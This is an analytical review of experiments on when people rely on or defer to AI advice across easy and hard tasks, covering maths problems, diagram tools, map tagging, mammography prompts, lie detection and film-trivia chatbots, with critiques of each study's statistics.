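In theory, someone who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI can never settle on the best division of tasks between people and the AI. They place people and machines on a single scale of ability, so they infer that an AI that beats people on hard problems will also beat them on easy ones. They will end up using the AI for everything or for nothing, regardless of difficulty.

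Most participants did not behave like this. The researchers described the AI to one group as a humanlike assistant called Morgan and to another as a "black box". In the Morgan group, 55% chose the best division and 34% used the AI for everything, compared with 73% and 15% in the black box group. Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that presenting an AI as humanlike encourages people to expect humanlike errors.

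The improvement in choices is less certain than the fall in overuse. It appeared among 117 people who were told that the blue problems were at grade-school level and the green ones at high-school level. In an earlier sample of 309 people who were not told this, the black-box description also reduced the share who used the AI for everything, but it did not increase the share who chose the best division. Dreyfuss and Raux explain that many of these participants misjudged which problems were harder for people, since they never had to solve any.

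This design also rules out saving effort as a reason for choosing the AI only for hard problems, because participants did no maths whichever option they picked. They may have compared success rates, or they may have assumed from the start that computers suit hard problems and seen nothing to contradict it. Either way, people can rely on an AI more for hard tasks even when it saves them no effort.

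### Bidding for help with a diagram

Anthis and colleagues studied how the amount people will pay for an AI tool depends on whether it makes errors on easy or hard tasks. They showed 577 US adults ten of the tool's attempts to draw project-planning diagrams. Each attempt came with a sketch of the intended diagram and a written request, supposedly from another user. The simplest diagrams had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes with a fork or another departure from a straight line. To keep participants' attention, the researchers paid them 10 cents for each correct guess about whether the tool would succeed.

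The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see one, three or five errors on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. The diagrams appeared roughly from easy to hard or the reverse, to make the pattern easy to spot. Participants then saw a summary of the results, including the error rate.

In the second phase, participants saw eight new diagrams and bid for the chance to use the tool on each. If the tool produced the right diagram from their own written request, they earned 50 cents. They did not see the results until the end of the study, so they couldn't learn from them while bidding.

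The researchers used a bidding method called the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. A participant enters the most they would pay to use the tool, and the computer draws a random price. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the participant pays the price, not the bid, and uses the tool. Otherwise they keep their money. Participants do best by bidding exactly what the tool is worth to them. For example, if the tool is worth 30 cents to someone, they miss a bargain if they bid 20 cents and the price is 25, and they overpay if they bid 40 cents and the price is 35.

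A risk-neutral person, who cares only about average winnings, would bid 50 cents times the chance of success. The table shows this bid for someone who always writes a perfect request and assumes the observed error rate is the true one.

| Errors in ten diagrams | Value with a perfect request | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

People bid less after seeing more errors, as Anthis and colleagues had predicted. The evidence was stronger for the drop from one error to three (p = 0.009) than for the drop from three to five (p = 0.028). Both tests were one-sided, and the second result would narrowly miss the usual 0.05 threshold in a two-sided test.

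### Whether the bids were too low

All three average bids were below the tool's value with a perfect request, but success also depended on what participants wrote. Someone who expected to write an adequate request only 60% of the time should bid 27 cents after seeing one error, which matches the average bid. That person should bid 21 cents after three errors and 15 after five, but the average bids were higher. From one error to five, the average bid fell by 6 cents, while the tool's value with a perfect request fell by 20.

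This could still be a reasonable response, because ten diagrams are a small sample. Suppose someone starts out believing, as firmly as if they had already watched ten attempts, that the tool succeeds 70% of the time. After seeing one, three or five errors in ten more attempts, they should estimate its success rate at 80%, 70% or 60%. If they also expected to write an adequate request 70% of the time, their best bids would be 28, 24.5 and 21 cents, almost exactly what people bid on average. Other combinations of beliefs would fit as well, so the match does not show that people reasoned this way, only that low bids that change little are not in themselves evidence of bad judgement.

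### Errors on simple and complex diagrams

Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to discourage people more than errors on complex ones. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). The difference was no larger for people who saw several errors.

This result is consistent with the maths experiment, where failure on an easy item lowered people's estimates by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. With a reward of 50 cents, that difference is worth about 2.5 cents. The bids are compatible with a true difference of up to about 3 cents, and Anthis and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference of about 5 cents.

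They also tested whether a given number of errors on simple diagrams was at least as damaging as two more errors on complex ones, allowing a margin of 5 cents. The results supported this for three simple errors against five complex errors, but not for one against three. The positive result means little, because two additional errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents, which is less than the margin. Simple errors could therefore pass the test without being any worse than complex ones.

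Averaging the bids also hides whether people learned which diagrams the failures occurred on, which matters most for reliance on hard items. Someone who saw five failures on complex diagrams and understood the pattern perfectly should bid a lot for simple diagrams and little for complex ones, while someone who understood the pattern after five failures on simple diagrams should do the reverse. The second phase had two easier diagrams, four of middling difficulty and two harder ones, so these two people would bid about the same on average, as would two people who noticed no pattern. Comparing bids on simple and complex diagrams within each group would show whether people had learned the pattern.

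Errors on simple diagrams did have a larger effect on participants' questionnaire answers about how useful they expected AI to be (p = 0.036, again one-sided). Participants' beliefs may therefore have changed without much effect on their bids.

In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five errors on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones, but people who followed AI more closely did not. After five simple errors, the people who followed AI least also bid 9 cents less than those who followed it most. Anthis and colleagues report a standard error of only 1 cent for that gap, about the same as for comparisons using the whole sample, even though each condition had about 96 people. This suggests that the analysis treated each person's eight bids as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

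### Expected errors and predictable errors

To explain their results, Anthis and colleagues distinguish alignment from clarity. Alignment is how well an AI's pattern of strengths and weaknesses fits what a person already expected. Clarity is how sure the person is about what that pattern is. A calculator's abilities are very different from a human's, since it excels at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but people rely on it without hesitation because they know what it can do.

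People need fewer examples to recognise an error pattern they already expect, but they can also learn an unexpected one if it is obvious enough or they have enough experience. In the diagram experiment, failures on simple diagrams matched expectations less well than failures on complex ones, but both patterns were about equally easy to see. If reliance depends more on how clear a pattern is than on how well it aligns with expectations, bids should be similar for both patterns.

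The experiment did not vary how clear the pattern of errors was, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Anthis and colleagues propose a test in which errors either depend on something hard to notice, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels, or occur at random. They expect hiding the pattern to reduce reliance more than placing the errors on simple diagrams did. The parenting experiment is a possible counterexample, because strange errors discouraged people there. But strange errors may also have made Dewey harder to predict, in which case both accounts would fit the result.

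### Beliefs carried from one task to the next

People usually use an AI for one kind of task before trying it on another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how much of their opinion of the AI people carry over from one task to the next. In random order, 240 people did ten items each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about images (7,200 trials in total). The researchers wrote the AI's answers in advance, making 30% of them right for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for images.

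On each item, participants chose whether to answer themselves or use the AI's answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

Participants who ended one task with a 10-point higher opinion of the AI began the next with an opinion about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational benchmark. This seems too strict, because the same system did all three tasks and participants could reasonably guess that a system good at one would be somewhat better than average at another. The carryover was a mistake here only because the researchers had set the system's accuracy separately for each task.

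Some of the link could come from people who are optimistic about AI in every task. However, the AI's accuracy in one task predicted people's opinions at the start of the next, as long as the analysis left out their opinions at the end of the first. Since the order of the tasks was random, this is better evidence that experience with one task changed expectations for another.

Participants also learned slowly within each task. Before starting, they had said how much a right or a wrong answer would change their opinion. Biswas and colleagues used these replies to calculate how much each person's opinion should change after every answer, but opinions changed only about half that much. This slow learning could also help explain why bids for the diagram tool changed so little with the number of errors.

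Each 10-point increase in people's opinion of the AI raised the odds that they used its answer by about 21%, and each 10-point increase in their self-confidence lowered those odds by about 14%, with the other belief held constant. The two effects are fairly close in size, as we would expect if people compare the AI's accuracy with their own, although Biswas and colleagues describe beliefs about the AI as the main influence.

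The three tasks differed in kind, so the experiment does not show how beliefs about the AI carry over from easy to hard items of the same kind. If they carry over similarly and an AI is less accurate on hard items, people who have watched it succeed on easy ones will at first overestimate its accuracy on the hard ones and will correct that estimate slowly.

### What these beliefs imply about deferring

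Dreyfuss and Raux's participants expected ChatGPT's accuracy to fall only about half as much as people's on harder problems. That belief alone could justify relying on it more for those problems. If people instead expected an AI's accuracy to fall as much as their own, greater reliance on hard items would need another explanation, such as saved effort. Researchers who want to attribute such reliance to effort therefore need to ask participants how accurate they expect both the AI and themselves to be on the hard items.

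## Cases where the AI also does worse on hard tasks

In the maze experiments, the AI was equally accurate at every maze size, so people who deferred out of habit could do about as well as people who judged when to defer. These two approaches should lead to different results when the AI gets worse on harder tasks. In a few studies the AI did get worse, either because it struggled with the same items as people or because researchers picked items on which it failed.

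### Finding sick people on a map

*Guided By AI* (Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley, 2024) gave people a map of a fictional city with 2,000 social media posts on it and up to ten minutes to tag the posts that mentioned illness. About 36% of the posts mentioned illness on the easy map and about 9% on the hard one. Of the 392 people analyzed, 85 worked alone. For the other 307, an AI learned from their tags and highlighted ten more posts that looked similar to the tagged ones.

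The AI's suggestions were less accurate on the hard map, where it had fewer relevant posts to find, but people used them more. The AI had suggested 57% of the posts people acted on in the hard map, compared with 50% in the easy map (p = 0.039). Difficulty accounted for only about 1% of the variation between people in how much they used the suggestions.

The way Ha and colleagues measured use may also explain some of the difference. They counted a suggestion as used even if the person marked it as irrelevant, which people had more reason to do on the hard map. They also counted it if the person would have picked that post anyway. The hard map had about 180 posts about illness, compared with 720 on the easy one, so a person choosing among them at random would pick one of the AI's ten suggestions up to 6% of the time on the hard map and about 1% on the easy one.

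Using the AI more on the hard map, where it was less accurate, was not necessarily a mistake, because searching alone was also harder there. If reading a post takes five seconds, and 80% of the AI's suggestions are relevant on the easy map and 60% on the hard one, a person who reads only the suggestions finds a relevant post about every 6 seconds on the easy map and every 8 on the hard one. Opening posts at random would take about 14 seconds per relevant post on the easy map and 56 on the hard one. The AI would then save about 8 seconds per find on the easy map and 47 on the hard one. The actual saving was smaller, because people could also search by keyword. Without the AI, the median person still tagged 50 posts on the hard map, compared with 70 on the easy one. Even so, the benchmark level of reliance was probably higher on the hard map, and people did rely on the AI more there.

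People also accepted few bad suggestions. On the hard map, 2.97% of the suggestions they accepted were irrelevant, compared with 1.45% on the easy map. Someone who tagged 60 posts on the hard map would have taken about 34 of them from the AI's suggestions, and about one of those would have been irrelevant.

Ha and colleagues call this overreliance, but they measured how much of the accepted advice was wrong, rather than how often people accepted wrong advice. Their figure rises whenever the AI makes more errors, even if people stay just as careful. For example, if people are always an eighth as likely to accept an irrelevant suggestion as a relevant one, increasing the share of irrelevant suggestions from 10% to 20% raises the figure from 1.4% to 3.0%, almost exactly the change Ha and colleagues found.

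The misfire was small because people could see the AI's mistakes. A short post takes a few seconds to read on either map, so checking stayed quick as the task got harder and was worthwhile at almost any error rate.

Participants also said they trusted the AI slightly less on the hard map, the opposite of what Ha and colleagues had predicted. The evidence is weak (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test, so about 0.08 in a two-sided one), and participants' trust did not vary with how accurate the AI had been for them.

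### Cancers that both readers and software missed

A doctor cannot settle whether a mammogram shows cancer by looking at it for a few more seconds. Early computer-aided detection tools marked areas that might be cancerous so that readers would not overlook them. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a British trial of one such tool, the R2 ImageChecker M1000. Fifty readers, most of them radiologists, examined mammograms from 180 women, 60 of whom had cancer. They examined each woman's mammograms twice, once with the tool's prompts and once without. The original analysis, published in 2004, found that on average the prompts did not significantly change how many cancers readers caught.

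Povyakalo and colleagues looked for differences that this average could hide. They called a cancer difficult if at least half of the readers missed it when working alone. They ranked readers by the share of cancers each reader caught minus the share of healthy women that reader wrongly recalled for more tests.

| Share of cancers found | 45 easier cancers | 15 difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 44 weaker readers, alone | 90% | 29% |
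| 6 strongest readers, alone | 92% | 40% |
| Tool, alone | 82% | 27% |

The tool was therefore weakest where readers most needed help. It also prompted 36 of the 40 cancers that doctors had caught in routine screening, but only 9 of the 20 that they had missed. (The two sets of counts do not agree exactly, since the first implies 41 prompted cancers and the second 45.)

With prompts, the weaker readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers (95% interval 0.3 to 2.8), but the strongest readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones (3.4 to 25.7).

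The readers were told to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the tool's output, so a reader who used the prompts only as reminders should have found at least as many cancers with them as without. A drop in detections suggests that some readers searched less carefully or took the absence of a prompt as reassurance.

A missing prompt is some evidence that an area is harmless, but how much depends on how hard the cancer is to detect. The tool left 18% of the easier cancers and 73% of the difficult ones unmarked. If it leaves 80% of harmless but suspicious-looking areas unmarked, a missing prompt should cut the odds of an easier cancer to about a fifth of what they were (18/80), but the odds of a difficult one only to about nine tenths (73/80). A reader who knew only the tool's average miss rate of 32% would cut the odds to two fifths in both cases, and would therefore dismiss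 some faint signs of cancer that they would have acted on without the tool.

The harm to the strongest readers is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Povyakalo and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory, and they separated the six strongest readers from the rest after seeing where the tool appeared to cause harm.

Povyakalo and colleagues also identified the strongest readers from the same unaided readings that they compared with the prompted ones. Some of those readers had probably been lucky, and their luck would not carry over to a second reading. On the difficult cancers, the strongest readers were 11 points ahead of the others. If that whole lead was luck, they would have lost 11 of the 14.5 points even without the tool. Povyakalo and colleagues consider this problem minor because the correlation between readers' overall ability and the share of cancers they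 found was not significant, but it was close (p = 0.08).

The result is hard to interpret for two other reasons. If missing prompts misled the strongest readers, the harm should be concentrated in the cancers that the tool missed, but there was no significant effect for those cancers alone. The analysis also covered only women with cancer. A reader who recalls fewer women misses more cancers but also raises fewer false alarms, so we can't tell from this analysis whether the six readers' decisions got worse overall.

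An earlier study by the same group gives more direct evidence of harm. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues gave 20 readers from the trial another 60 cases with prompts. Thirty were cancers, chosen so that the tool missed 20 of them. The readers caught only 52% of the cancers. To check whether the cases were simply hard, the researchers then showed them to 19 other readers without the tool. They caught significantly more cancers, and the difference was largest for those the tool had missed.

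The researchers added the second group only after seeing the first group's poor results, so they did not assign readers to the two groups at random. But the first group included 12 consultant radiologists, the most qualified type of reader, compared with six in the second, so the most obvious difference between the groups should have favoured the first.

The readers with prompts had reason to trust the tool, which had marked about 70% of the cancers in the main trial. In the new set it marked only a third. Alberdi and colleagues made the new set resemble the old ones so that readers would not notice the tool's worse performance and become more cautious. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people apply an AI's general record to cases on which it does much worse.

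Current systems have a better record. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that, in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, with the same rate of false alarms.

### Spotting liars with a poor adviser

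The mammogram readers had no figures for the tool's accuracy on the cases they were reading. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested whether such figures help. They used transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American game show from the 1950s in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two of them are lying. Each of 545 participants read five transcripts and picked the contestant they believed. They then saw an AI's pick for each transcript and chose whether to switch to it. They earned $3 if their final answer on one randomly chosen transcript was right.

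The AI's picks came from GPT-4, which had identified the right person in 56% of 132 transcripts. The researchers made three sets of five from these transcripts, with one, two and three correct AI picks respectively. About half of the participants learned how many picks were correct before deciding whether to switch.

| AI right on | Participants knew this | Right before advice | Right after advice | Switched to the AI's pick |
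|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | No | 30.1% | 25.5% | 21.5% |
| 1 of 5 | Yes | 25.5% | 25.1% | 13.6% |
| 2 of 5 | No | 39.8% | 37.5% | 24.3% |
| 2 of 5 | Yes | 41.8% | 44.0% | 17.1% |
| 3 of 5 | No | 37.4% | 47.9% | 24.9% |
| 3 of 5 | Yes | 36.2% | 46.2% | 22.9% |

The transcripts on which the AI did worst were also the hardest for people. Participants were right on 28% of them before seeing any advice, compared with 41% and 37% in the other two sets. They switched more often on transcripts they had rated as more difficult.

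With three contestants, a random pick is right a third of the time, so an adviser that is right one time in five does worse than guessing. People who knew the AI's record should not have switched to its answer, however unsure they felt. It would have been better to rule out the contestant it picked, because a guess between the other two would be right 40% of the time on average. The experiment did not allow this, since participants could only keep their own answer or take the AI's.

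Participants who did not know the poor adviser's record switched on about a fifth of the transcripts, and their accuracy fell significantly below what they had achieved alone. Those who knew the record switched less, about 0.7 times in five transcripts, and their accuracy barely changed. (The paper reports this change as a gain of 0.4 points, but its own figures give a loss of 0.4.) These participants knew that the AI was right on exactly one of the five, so some who switched may have been trying to guess which one.

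The drop in switching is better evidence that disclosure helped than the difference in accuracy is. Both groups ended at about 25% accuracy, and the informed group lost less mainly because it started lower. That initial difference must be due to chance, since neither group had heard of the AI yet.

When Bhattacharya and colleagues asked participants how many of the AI's five picks were right, the average answer was about three, or 60%, whichever set they had seen. This is close to GPT-4's overall accuracy of 56%. The participants who lost accuracy were nearly right about the AI in general, and wrong only about the transcripts the researchers had selected. Someone who expects the AI to be right 60% of the time, and who realises that they are close to guessing, should switch to the AI's answer whenever it differs from their own.

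### Film questions that a chatbot got wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants in total, in which the AI advice was almost always wrong. Participants received six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer. The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a small language model. The researchers chose details that online texts rarely mention so that the model would generate made-up answers.

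When pay did not depend on the answers, people without the AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly across the experiments, compared with 9.2% for people with it. One experiment, with 812 people, also measured confidence. Half of its participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by declining to answer.

| | No AI, no money | AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, money |
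|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Average confidence (0 to 100) | 30 | 76 | 38 | 74 |

People without the AI judged their own accuracy well on average. Their confidence was 30, and they were right 28% of the time. Access to the AI raised confidence to 76 and cut accuracy to 10%. So people who recognise how little they know can still go wrong if they misjudge the adviser.

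Under the payment rule, people should answer only when they have more than a 50% chance of being right. Even people without the AI answered too often by that standard. Based on the figures in the table, they would lose about 8 cents over the six questions and people with the AI would lose about 38 cents, while declining every question would cost nothing.

Following the AI may have been sensible delegation even though its advice was usually wrong. The researchers argue that it cannot have been, but participants did not know how often the AI was wrong, and anyone who expected it to be right more than half the time had good reason to follow it. That expectation would have been reasonable for a better model, and participants never learned which model they were using. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest question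 but often got the others right.

Money made people more sceptical even of advice they had not asked for. In the last experiment, advice appeared automatically beside every question. The chance to win or lose money raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14%, so people must have rejected more of the advice. That share was still well below the 27% that others achieved with no advice. Because nearly all the advice was wrong, it is unclear from this result whether people had become better at recognising errors or were just less willing to listen.

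These experiments show how large the loss can be when an AI fails on questions that people cannot answer themselves. On an easier question, such as the colour of Superman's cape, most people would have noticed a wrong answer. But all six questions were hard, so the experiments cannot show whether people would have trusted the same model less on easy ones.

### When it helps to disclose the AI's accuracy

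People lost the least where they could recognise the AI's errors. In the map task, they could read each post, so a less accurate AI did little harm. In crowd counting, they stopped favouring correct advice over incorrect advice on the hard pictures, where errors were difficult to see. When people cannot recognise errors, they need another way to learn how far to trust the AI on that kind of item.

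One remedy is to disclose the AI's accuracy, which reduced switching to the two weaker advisers in the lie-detection experiment. But participants there saw the AI's accuracy on the same five transcripts they had just read, whereas a company would normally publish an average over a large set of tests. The equivalent average for GPT-4 was 56%, which would only have confirmed what participants already believed, so they would probably have kept switching to the poor adviser's picks.

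Knowing the AI's average accuracy can even make decisions worse if the AI is less accurate on hard items. Suppose two thirds of the items are easy and one third are hard, and a person knows their own accuracy on each kind.

| Who answers | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 95% | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Person who knows only that the AI averages 80% | 90% (keeps them) | 50% (hands them over) | 77% |
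| Person who knows both of the AI's rates | 95% (hands them over) | 60% (keeps them) | 83% |

A person who knows only the AI's average accuracy compares it with their own 90% on easy items and 60% on hard ones, so they hand over the hard items and keep the easy ones. The result is worse than if either the person or the AI had done everything. With separate figures for easy and hard items, the person would hand over the easy ones instead. This may have happened to some extent in the photograph experiments of Fügener and colleagues, where participants knew only the AI's average accuracy.

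People also need to know how accurate they are themselves. In the lie-detection experiment, participants who knew that the AI was right on three of their five transcripts would have scored 60% by always following it, but they reached only 46%. Their average confidence in their own answers was also about 60%, so the AI seemed no more accurate than they were, but those answers had been right only 36% of the time. Telling them their own score might have helped more than telling them the AI's.

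Even when people have accurate figures on an adviser's performance, they may not fully apply them to single decisions. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes a study in which people gave better advisers too little weight, partly because they struggled to turn what they knew about an adviser in general into adjustments on particular questions. People may accept that an adviser is usually better than they are, but too often decide that the current case is an exception. The same habit could lead people to follow an AI's plausible-looking answer to a hard question, even if they accept that the AI is unreliable on hard questions.

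Feedback can replace disclosure only if it covers the hard items and arrives soon enough to learn from. In breast screening, a cancer that a reader and the software both miss may go undetected until a doctor diagnoses it between screening rounds, up to two years later. By then the reader will have seen the software succeed on many easier cancers. Feedback that comes mostly from easy items could strengthen a false belief about where the AI fails.

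### A trial with right and wrong advice at two levels of difficulty

None of these studies varied task difficulty and the correctness of advice independently. *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations* (Cao, 2026), a trial registered in August 2026, is designed to do so. About 300 people in China and 300 in the United States will each complete eight reasoning and decision-making tasks with an AI's recommendation. Some tasks will be easy and some difficult, and some recommendations will be right and some wrong. Data collection was due to run until November 11, 2026, and the project until the end of February 2027. The registration lists no results yet.

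The main outcome is whether the final answer is right, and participants also rate their confidence from 1 to 5. With about 4,800 answers, the trial could show whether wrong advice reduces accuracy more on difficult tasks, and whether people who follow it on those tasks are less confident.

Final answers alone do not show whether people rely on advice differently when a task is difficult. The gap between people's accuracy after right advice and after wrong advice measures how much the advice changed their answers. But this gap, like the usual overreliance figure, can grow with difficulty even if people treat advice the same way. Suppose that without help, people would be right 80% of the time on easy tasks and 40% on difficult ones. On both, when the AI disagrees with them, they accept right advice 60% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time.

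| | Right after right advice | Right after wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 92% | 64% | 28 points |
| Difficult tasks | 76% | 32% | 44 points |

The gap grows by 16 points only because these people start out wrong more often on difficult tasks. To rule out this explanation, Cao would need either to record each participant's answer before showing the advice or to include a group that works without the AI, and neither appears in the public part of the registration.

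The design could also leave the AI equally accurate on easy and difficult tasks, depending on how the schedule divides the wrong recommendations between them. It would then test whether people can recognise bad advice on a difficult task, but not whether they would learn that an AI had become less reliable on difficult tasks. A version that tests both would make the AI wrong more often on difficult tasks and tell only some participants about this.
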